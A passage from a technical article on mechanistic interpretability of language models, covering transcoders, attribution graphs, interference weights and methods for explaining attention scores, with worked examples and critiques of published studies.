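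The percentages therefore overstate how many features the weights fully describe. One layer-3 feature passes the test because the word "receptor" activates it on its own. The feature also fires on code that draws plots, and an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. But those words don't activate it on their own, so WeightLens discards them.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer a second method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. For each input, it finds the earlier tokens that contributed most through attention heads and hides the rest of the text. It also groups the inputs by the upstream features and heads responsible, and a language model describes each group. For a layer-12 feature that seemed to fire on all kinds of nouns, the remaining tokens showed that each noun referred to something already mentioned or marked by a word like "this" or "former".

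Features in layer 0 had 1.05 groups on average, compared with 4.5 in layer 7 and nearly 3 in layers 12 and 21. If the grouping is right, a typical feature in the middle of the model has several separate causes, and even a short formula for it would need terms for all of them. The researchers say that different clustering settings might give fewer, more general groups.

### A formula for the replacement

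The formula is exact for the transcoder. It describes the original MLP only as well as the transcoder imitates it, and that can be rather badly. In two of the blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues measured the target's activation in the original model and again after replacing all earlier MLPs with transcoders:

| Feature | Prompt | Original model | Earlier MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
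| Semicolon in a citation | "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| Semicolon in a citation | "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.13 | 4.91 |
| "Caught" | "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| "Caught" | "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |

With transcoders, the semicolon feature behaves correctly but at less than half its normal strength. The "caught" feature responds to the participle, as in "was caught", and the transcoders lose most of the distinction between this and the past tense. A formula based on them would predict a strong activation on "He caught the ball", where the actual activation is almost zero. These errors come from using eight transcoders in a row, so each one alone may be more accurate, but tracing a feature back to the tokens requires all eight.

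Comparing outputs is also a weak test, because a transcoder can produce the right output by a different mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore also compares Jacobians, the matrices of gradients of all of a layer's outputs with respect to all its inputs. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. This figure gives equal weight to every input direction, including those along which real activations hardly vary, so it may make the transcoder look worse than it is. Still, keeping only the most active neurons gave a closer match in the later layers.

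### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied what transcoders add to a model's existing neurons, using 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, all of which have gated layers. A gated neuron with a large output is close to a product of two linear functions. In the toy case, the product ab split into a term for a + b and a term for a − b. Similarly, a gated neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two input vectors when its output is strongly positive and to their difference when it is strongly negative. The researchers therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its output.

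They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both match those of the same MLP neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches can't be due to chance, because random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than the others. With the lower threshold, at a single layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they make up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of the activations. In Gemma 3 27B the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. With a threshold of 0.7, their share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is usually lower in the first half.

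Neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's gradients. In the Gemma 3 4B layer, neuron features alone reach a similarity of about 0.3, while the other features alone reach about 0.05.

The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and counted the features that appeared in both. They did this for TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token, and JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature.

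| Transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B | Neuron features | Features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, about 32,000 features | 8,100 | 9,800 |
| TopK, about 1 million features | 11,500 | 22,000 |
| JumpReLU, about 262,000 features | 13,000 | 67,000 |

In the small TopK transcoder, 7,600 of the 9,800 repeated features were neuron features. Many of the remaining features in a larger TopK transcoder had barely moved from their random starting directions, which suggests they are partly arbitrary. If so, a formula that uses them describes one training run of the transcoder more than it describes the model.

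The JumpReLU result doesn't fit this account, though. At most a fifth of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features, and most active features had moved far from their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these repeated features. They claim in their abstract that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP, which seems too strong given that most of the published transcoders they studied use JumpReLU.

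### Are neurons the wrong unit after all?

Researchers first turned to dictionaries because some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski agree that such neurons exist, but find that their meanings are more mixed when they are weakly active. They showed a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked which unit another text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but clearly worse when they came from the whole range. In the Gemma 3 4B layer, neuron features are active only about a third as often as the neurons they match. Many of these features may be neurons with a higher threshold, which removes the weak activations where the meanings get mixed up.

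A small number of neurons per token can also replace the full MLP fairly well. The researchers kept the 32 to 128 most active neurons on each token and set the others to zero. This worked badly until they trained a linear map to correct the output. With the map, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. The comparison favours the neurons because the map was trained partly to keep the predictions close, while the published transcoders apparently were not.

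Transcoders represent specific combinations better than neurons do. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", the researchers picked the feature or neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each pair. The pair appeared in the most strongly activating text for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features and for none of the neurons. In a later layer of the same model, the Russian word for "red" activated three neurons that each had several meanings, while some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clean feature for "red". The researchers aren't sure whether the model itself uses these combinations.

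So neurons look like reasonable units in the later layers when they are strongly active, while the older view fits better in early layers and for rare combinations. For a given target, it makes sense to check which of its upstream transcoder features match neurons. When a feature matches a neuron, the neuron's own formula has no imitation error, but it is a gated product instead of a ReLU of a sum. Leaving out weak activations also introduces some error. For features without a matching neuron, we have to test the transcoder's formula by intervening on the original model.

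## Tracing a feature through many layers

We can trace a target back through the layers to the tokens by repeating the transcoder step. In the two-step toy example, now with transcoder features, n = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) feeds into t = ReLU(3n − 1). When a and b are both 1, each contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to t, and the biases contribute −3 × 3 = −9 and −1. These add up to 2, the correct activation.

The weights 2 and 3 are the same for every input, but we can multiply them along a path only on inputs where every feature in between is active.

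A real model has far too many paths to list. Suppose 44 transcoder features are active at each layer, the average for one Pythia-410M transcoder. A path can go through one of the 44 or skip the layer by staying in the residual stream, which makes 45 options per layer and 45¹⁰, or about 34 quadrillion, paths across ten layers. In a layer with 12 heads, attention adds another 120 options at the tenth token of a text, one for each head and source position. But if we know which features are active and hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed, every step is linear, and one backward pass adds up all the paths into a target.

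### Gradients or fixed connections

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) build causal graphs of SAE features to explain a model's behaviour, such as its choice of the next word. Like most methods at the time, theirs uses gradients to estimate how much each feature matters and keeps those above a threshold. The pipeline needs no human supervision, and they used it to find thousands of circuits. They also made a classifier generalise better by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. But the original MLPs remain between the SAE features, so the connections are linear approximations around one input, with the weaknesses described earlier.

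Ge and colleagues avoid this approximation with their transcoders. In their "linear computation graph", the nodes are the features active on one input, and each connection through an MLP has a fixed weight. They remove the SAE error terms from the graph because nobody can interpret them. They trace back from the target and stop at any node whose attribution is below a threshold. The more common procedure completes the backward pass first and removes weak nodes afterwards, so an early feature can get credit for effects that run through nodes no longer in the graph. On 20 sentences in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people received something, stopping at weak nodes during the trace recovered more of the model's output for the same number of nodes.

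In their graphs, the attributions of the leaves, the nodes with no inputs, add up to the target's activation, so it is easy to check how much of that activation a pruned graph still covers. Their formula for a node has no bias, but a transcoder feature has one, so we have to count the biases as leaves too. In the toy example, leaving them out would give 12 instead of 2.

One of their targets is an attention-output feature in layer 1 that is active inside square brackets. They traced it on the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A feature for opening brackets contributed 104.1% of the target's activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". A share above 100% means that the other contributions are negative overall. At "3", which follows a closing bracket, they cancel more than two thirds of the opening brackets' contribution, and most of that cancellation comes from a feature for "]". On average,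 83.8% of the opening brackets' contribution went through a single attention head. The target's activation is roughly "opening brackets minus closing brackets", but the coefficients depend on how strongly the head attends to each bracket, which changes as the text continues.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ordinary transcoders often produce long chains of nearly identical features. In many models the residual stream's norm grows from layer to layer, so the model has to amplify older information to keep it from being drowned out. Each layer's transcoder then needs its own copy of the same feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace these separate transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

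aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏˡaᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ contains the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷˡ is the reconstructed MLP output. The matrix Dᵏˡ contains the decoder vectors that features from layer k use to write to layer l. Training minimises the total reconstruction error across all layers, plus a penalty for using many features.

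For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the path through the separate transcoders had seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. On an analogy about capitals, the average path from the tokens to the output was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match what the model does. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version doesn't show this. Ameisen and co-authors acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, their graph misrepresents it. This is a drawback for anyone trying to find which layer computes a feature. Training also takes a lot of compute, which they estimate at about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end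 AI chip, for Gemma 2 9B.

### An attribution graph step by step

Ameisen's team use the cross-layer transcoder to build an attribution graph, which shows how features on one prompt lead to an output or to another feature. The procedure has five steps:

1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction. On its own, this changes the model considerably. In an 18-layer research model with 10 million transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. (These were fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.)
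2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at the values they take there.
3. Add the error terms, which are the differences between the original MLP outputs and the reconstructions on this prompt. All activations and outputs now match the original exactly.
4. Trace back from each target's encoder vector to get the attribution of every upstream feature, token embedding and error term.
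5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the result.

The target's pre-activation is then exactly

h = Σₛ aₛ(Vₛ + Kₛ) + T + R + b

where s runs over all active upstream features at the same or earlier token positions.

| Term | Meaning | On other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| aₛ | Activation of upstream feature s | Changes |
| Vₛ | Virtual weight through the residual stream, for features at the target's own position | Stays the same |
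| Kₛ | Strength of all routes from s through attention heads | Changes with the attention weights and normalisation |
| T | Contribution of the token embeddings | Changes with the tokens and attention weights |
| R | Contribution of the error terms | Changes, and no formula predicts it |
| b | Bias | Stays the same |

If the transcoder reads the residual stream after normalisation, the scale also multiplies Vₛ.

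In the toy case, suppose that negation, a, is active at an earlier token and reaches the target through an attention head. If the head's weights give a strength of 4 and its attention weight on that token is 0.5, then K is 2 and the pre-activation is 2a + 2b − 3, as before. If the attention weight is 0.1 on another prompt, the pre-activation with both features on is 0.4 + 2 − 3 = −0.6, so the target is off, although the first prompt's graph predicts an activation of 1. The graph shows how much information a head moved but not why it attended to that token.

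Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank the nodes, the researchers take the absolute values of all edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. This deals with the exponential number of paths in one matrix inversion. Using absolute values also keeps large positive and negative inputs that cancel each other, such as the two kinds of bracket in the earlier example.

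The researchers show how pruning reduces a graph's completeness on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for. Inputs from error terms or pruned nodes count as unexplained.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

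Their default setting keeps 55 nodes for this one token on one prompt. To make graphs easier to read, they also group similar nodes by hand. On another made-up acronym, for instance, they group three features for the word "Digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter, D, matters there.

The match in step 3 is exact only as long as nothing changes. To test it under changes, the team changed features in both the adjusted model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long paths are therefore less trustworthy than single steps, even when every number in the graph is correct for the prompt.

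### Interference between virtual weights

The virtual weights V come from the transcoder's weights alone, so they are the same for every prompt. The main obstacle to reading a general formula from them is interference, where many pairs of features have large virtual weights between them but never fire together.

Interference follows from superposition. A model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, 4,096 transcoder features and 4,096 possible output tokens has 16.8 million virtual weights between features and tokens. Each weight is a dot product of two 256-dimensional vectors, but these vectors contain only 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't set each weight separately. Getting the useful weights right means leaving many others with arbitrary values that do little harm on ordinary text.

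A follow-up study from 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured this in a one-layer model of that size. The largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has on the prediction makes the prediction worse, but other paths normally outweigh it. The researchers estimated each weight's effect on the output probabilities over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. They couldn't have chosen these weights by size, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. Even after strict filtering, the helpful virtual weights outnumbered the original model's parameters, so removing interference alone doesn't make the description short.

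In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, many connected features that were never active together in this text. Some of these pairs may be active together in other text, so their weights may not all be interference.

Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem, because on any one prompt an inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives this as the primary motivation for studying such graphs. For a general formula, we need another way to decide which weights matter.

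### Correcting for co-activation

Ameisen's group multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the upstream feature is when the target is active. They call the result the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V × E[aₜaₛ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the upstream and target features, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the upstream feature's average activation, weighted by the target's. In an invented example, a target has four upstream features:

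| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related concept | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on nearly every token | 0.02 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Inhibitor that always switches the target off | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature, which had the largest virtual weight. But it also ranks the feature with the tiny weight first, and it discards the inhibitor because the inhibitor always suppresses the target. In practice, ranking by TWERA brought up many more connections that made sense for a feature that promotes names of games. However, Ameisen and colleagues report that many extremely small virtual weights get a high TWERA and that the method handles inhibition badly.

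TWERA also makes the result depend on data again. If the related concept appears with the target half as often in another collection of texts, its TWERA falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the model hasn't changed. For the same reason, a formula for the target's activation still has to use the original weights as coefficients rather than TWERA values, which only rank the connections.

Whether we can drop the interference weights depends on which inputs the formula should cover. If the unrelated feature ever occurs together with the target's other inputs, its weight of 3.0 will increase the target's activation, and a formula without that weight will be wrong. Olah and his co-authors mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A formula that omits these weights could therefore describe ordinary text well and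 still be wrong on adversarial examples.

### Adding two-digit numbers

We can restrict the formula to a narrow set of inputs instead of weighting connections by co-activation. Ameisen and colleagues do this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. For these inputs, the 100 × 100 grid of activations shows exactly when a feature fires, so we don't have to infer it from examples. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), continues the analysis.

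For 36 + 59, the attribution graph has two main paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit:

| Step | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Number to add | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Look-up | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The two sums together determine the answer, 95. The look-up feature for the last digit works like the AND gate in the toy case, since it activates only when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9.

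A short argument shows why the look-up step is necessary. If a feature receives separate inputs from the two numbers, its pre-activation has the form g(x) + h(y). Suppose it is meant to fire whenever the sum is 5. The pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) = g(1) + h(3) + g(2) + h(4)

If the two on the left are both above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate layer of features for particular combinations. A feature for sums ending in 5 can combine the look-up features for all the pairs of digits whose sums end in 5, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. There are five such pairs if order is ignored, so the formula would be an OR of five ANDs.

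The virtual weights support this account. When the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, most of the remaining connections made sense, including those from the look-up features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 to features for numbers ending in 5. Addition probably suits this approach because once attention has brought both numbers to the equals sign, the later steps happen there without further attention.

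Researchers tested the graph for 36 + 59 by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the approximate-size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 should give 92. These changed answers are better evidence for the graph than the direct effect of one feature on the next. With attention frozen, that effect is almost certain to match the graph because the same weights determine both.

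Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6 + 9 feature also fires outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year, 1995, apparently because the model adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal started. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. How the model detects that a citation requires addition remains unexplained.

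The researchers know which of the 10,000 problems activate each of these features, but the interventions they describe cover only 36 + 59 and the citation. A closed-form explanation of the "ends in 5" feature would still require writing out the formula with its coefficients and comparing its output with the feature's activation on every problem. Even so, this is one of the best examples of human-readable, input-independent connections. It also shows how labels can mislead. From ordinary text alone, the researchers had labelled the 6 + 9 feature "sum ends in 5" because a 5 usually followed, which described the feature's effect but not its computation.

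The case isn't typical, however. Lindsey's team say their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these.

### Planning and image generation

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library for building attribution graphs on models with public weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used it on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "a" or "an".

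The researchers tested whether the path has two steps. Multiplying the planning features by five made models much more likely to choose "an" where they had previously failed. When the researchers repeated this but froze all other features, so that only direct effects on the output remained, the effect was much weaker and hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect must run through intermediate features. This is good evidence that the "accountant" feature affects the output through multiple steps, but the interventions don't test how the model computes that feature from the description of the job.

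Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, start from a target feature in FLUX.1, a model that generates images by removing noise in several steps. They train separate transcoders for the model's text and image streams, then express the target's pre-activation as an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, input embeddings, error terms and a constant. Even when the target is off, the sum shows which inputs keep its pre-activation below zero. Each sum holds for one prompt, one position and one denoising step.

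Some interventions suggest that the graphs show real causes. One experiment tested ways to overcome the model's tendency to draw an object in its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen by co-activation.

The graphs are still much more complex than short formulas. Even when the same feature is merged across positions, a typical graph has 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Pruning reduces the nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the edges by a factor of about 10, leaving around 400 nodes and tens of thousands of edges to explain one feature on one prompt.

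## Explaining the part computed by attention

Attribution graphs don't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another, and for some features this leaves out most of the computation. To explain the theological "is" feature fully, for instance, we would have to explain why one head attends to "spirit" or "Plato". This requires a formula for the attention weights in terms of upstream features.

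### What a head copies and where it looks

Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two parts. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines how much it attends to each token.

Let αₛ be the attention weight on source position s, fᵢ(s) the activation of upstream feature i at that position, and A the matrix that combines the head's value and output weights. Leaving out error terms, the head contributes

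Σₛ αₛ Σᵢ fᵢ(s) (e·Adᵢ)

to the pre-activation of a target with encoder vector e. The bracket is a virtual weight through the OV circuit. As long as the attention weights stay fixed, the whole expression is linear in the upstream features.

To get the attention weights, the head first computes a score for each source position. It applies one linear map to the residual stream at the target's position t, which gives the query, and another to the stream at s, which gives the key. The score is their dot product, xₜᵀMxₛ, where M combines the query and key weights. If we write both residual streams as sums of features, the score becomes

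S(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(t) fⱼ(s) (dᵢᵀMdⱼ) + terms that involve biases and error terms

Each term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the target's position and one at the source. The bracket doesn't depend on the input, like an entry in the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, but the order of the features matters. For example, a head may attend from "then" back to "If" but not the other way around. In many models M also depends on the tokens' positions, so the same pair can have different scores at different distances.

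As with bilinear layers, the formula is exact if the normalisation is frozen, but it has many terms. A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 604 million ordered pairs per head. In GPT-2 small, the query and key weights of one head contain only about 98,000 numbers, so most of the pair scores are probably interference. If 50 features are active at each of the two positions, only 2,500 pairs contribute to the attention score.

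### What the softmax adds

The head turns its scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

αₛ = exp(S(t, s)) / Σᵣ exp(S(t, r))

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, A and B, with scores of 2 and 0. Then a third token, C, joins them with a score of 2:

| Source token | Score | Weight with A and B only | Weight with all three |
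|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| B | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| C | 2 | – | 0.47 |

Suppose A carries a feature that adds 4 times A's attention weight to the target's pre-activation, B and C add nothing, and the target's bias is −3. With two tokens, the pre-activation is 3.52 − 3 = 0.52, so the target is on. With three, it is 1.87 − 3 = −1.13, so the target is off. Token C has no connection to the target through the OV circuit, and the score between A and the target's position hasn't changed, so C switches the target off only by taking attention away from A.

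A target's activation therefore depends on every token that competes for the head's attention, and no list of pairwise connections is complete. For a target with input from one head only, we can write down exactly when it fires. Let cₛ be what token s would contribute if it received all the attention, and b the bias. Multiplying the pre-activation by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, shows that the target is on when

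Σₛ exp(S(t, s)) (cₛ + b) > 0

In the example, A contributes 7.4, B contributes −3 and C contributes −22.2. The sum would be positive without C, but C makes it negative. If C carried the same feature as A, it would contribute 7.4 instead, and the target would stay on.

The softmax also makes some large pair scores irrelevant. Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so scores of 102 and 100 give the same result as 2 and 0. A pair whose source feature is equally active on every token can make up most of each score without affecting where the head attends.

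### Attributing scores on one prompt

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic added the pair scores to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). For a given head and two positions, they rank the terms of the score by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, to find which heads are worth examining.

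The second step is hard with transcoders because a huge number of sequences of attention heads can connect two features several layers apart. The team therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that no connection passes through more than one attention layer. The drawback is that connections through MLPs are gradients again.

In one of their cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The graph for the answer "Yes" leads back to a feature for plausible properties of things, which gets strong input from features on the word "banana". If the prompt has "red" in place of "yellow", the model answers "No", and the graph leads back to a feature for discordant statements. But that feature also gets its input from "banana", and the differences between the two lists of upstream features don't explain why one feature fires rather than the other.

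The explanation is in the QK circuit, because different heads carry the information in the two cases. In one group of heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score and the pair "red" and "banana" lowers it. In the other group, the effects are reversed. Each group's OV circuit turns banana features into a different target feature. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No". This is good causal evidence that the model computes these two features largely by varying which heads attend to "banana".

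In another case, the model completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt. The relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the aunt and uncle features from the keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. So an intervention on one head may have little effect even if we have explained that head correctly.

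Kamath and colleagues note that their method explains the scores but not the competition between them. They can look up the scores of competing tokens, but they cannot automatically find the ones that matter.

### Rules extracted from weights

For a description that isn't tied to one prompt, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, convert the scores into rules. They trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small, so each target comes from a single head. The upstream features come from published SAEs on the residual stream. The rules take three forms:

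- **Skip-gram rules** say that the target fires when one feature is active at the current token and another is active at the same or an earlier token. One target in the first layer fires on "then" if "If" occurred earlier.
- **Absence rules** say that a certain earlier feature suppresses the target. Another first-layer target fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the text contains "twitter".
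- **Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. A third target is more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

To find skip-gram rules for a target, the researchers take the 100 upstream features with the largest virtual weights through the OV circuit. For each of these, they take the 100 features at the current position with the highest pair scores. This gives 10,000 candidate pairs, which they rank in one of two ways. The first uses only weights, multiplying the virtual weight by the pair score. The second uses a small set of texts to measure how strongly the target's activation responds to a change in each pair's score. The final description is an OR of the highest-ranked rules.

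They tested such descriptions on 100 randomly chosen features per head. Each description predicted that the target feature was on whenever at least one of the listed pairs was present. According to the paper, around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, and adding more rules improved the predictions. Ranking by response found more of the real activations with fewer rules, but also gave more false alarms. Features in higher layers needed more rules and still fitted worse. The researchers suggest that the upstream dictionary may be part of the reason.

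The test is rather easy, though. Half of the examples contain the target's strongest activations, and the other half are random texts where it is inactive. Suppose a description catches every real activation and wrongly predicts activation on 5% of other tokens. In a balanced test, about 95% of its positive predictions are correct. In ordinary text, only about 2% would be correct if the target is active on one token in 1,000. Friedman's team acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision. They also count precision as perfect when a description never predicts an activation, which may inflate the scores of shorter descriptions.

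A list of 100 rules is also long for a closed-form explanation, though it may still be readable if the rules follow a common pattern. For example, one feature responds to combinations of words like "vehicle" and "truck" with words like "cruise" and "seat". But the list predicts only whether the target is on, and it doesn't account for competition between tokens.

The absence rules show what we can miss because of this omission. In the web-address example, "twitter" has a higher pair score with "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), but its virtual weight to the target is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". It therefore hardly reduces the target's activation directly. Like token C in the softmax example, it mainly draws attention away from other tokens. We would be unlikely to discover this from texts that activate the target, because "twitter" is missing from them.

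To estimate how common such rules are, the researchers took each target's main skip-gram pair and looked for a distractor, an upstream feature with a higher pair score and a negative virtual weight. They found distractors for a majority of features overall. For the first layer, the paper gives the share as over a fourth in one passage and over a third in another. Distractors were more common in higher layers.

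These shares may be a poor guide to ordinary text, because a large dictionary will often contain a distractor by chance. If only ten other features have a higher pair score, and each is equally likely to have a positive or negative virtual weight, the probability of at least one distractor is 99.9%. Better evidence is that 5–25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the target was less active in those examples on average. For first-layer features, the team also inserted one to four copies of the distracting word before the text, and the activation fell further with each copy, as expected from the softmax formula.

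Counting rules follow from the same formula. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the start-of-text token and to every occurrence of "games". If there are n occurrences, they together receive n/(n + 1) of the attention. With the strength of 4 and bias of −3 used above, the target's pre-activation is 4n/(n + 1) − 3, which is zero at n = 3 and positive from the fourth occurrence on. Friedman and co-authors found only a few examples of counting, and their procedure doesn't extract such rules automatically.

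It also assumes that the same earlier feature attracts the attention and supplies the content, but these are often different features. For example, if a target fires when the previous token is an adjective, a feature for position may determine where the head attends, while a feature for adjectives determines what it copies. A complete rule would then need at least three features, and the search would cover far more combinations.

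### Which features steer the next layer's attention

Pair scores can also show which upstream features are important for attention in general. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed them between all features of an SAE and the heads in the following layer, for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They then applied the softmax as if each feature were a token and the SAE's other features were the tokens it could attend to.

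They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would give more than 95% of its attention to ten other features. A feature is a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most would give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

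These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In a real text, the softmax divides attention among tokens, each with many active features, whereas here it divides attention among single features. Liu and Deng also normalise each decoder vector on its own, as if that feature made up the entire residual stream. If each of two features accounts for a quarter of the stream's length, their real pair score is only a sixteenth as large, and the softmax is much less concentrated. The ranking of features is more reliable, since it stayed similar when they left out the normalisation, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 or higher at every layer tested.

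They checked the result by removing features from real prompts. In 93–100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention weights more than removing a comparison feature at the same token. In 88–98% of pairs, removing a key hub changed the attention from later tokens more than removing the comparison feature did. The change was typically about 100 times as large as the comparison feature's for query specialists, and between 9 and 37 times as large for key hubs.

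The comparison features had decoder vectors of nearly the same length, but the researchers apparently didn't match their activations. The specialist was at its peak on the prompt, while the comparison feature only had to be active. For small changes, the KL divergence used to measure query specialists grows with the square of the change. A tenfold difference in activation could therefore produce a ratio of 100 for query specialists and 10 for key hubs, even if these features had no special role in attention. The experiment confirms that they affect attention but doesn't establish how much more they affect it than other features do.

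In the Gemma models, features that clearly promote one group of related words tended to have lower pair scores than other features. So features with obvious labels may not be the best candidates when looking for those that determine where a head attends. In Llama's early layers the pattern was reversed, and features that recognise particular input tokens often scored higher.

### Counting characters in a line

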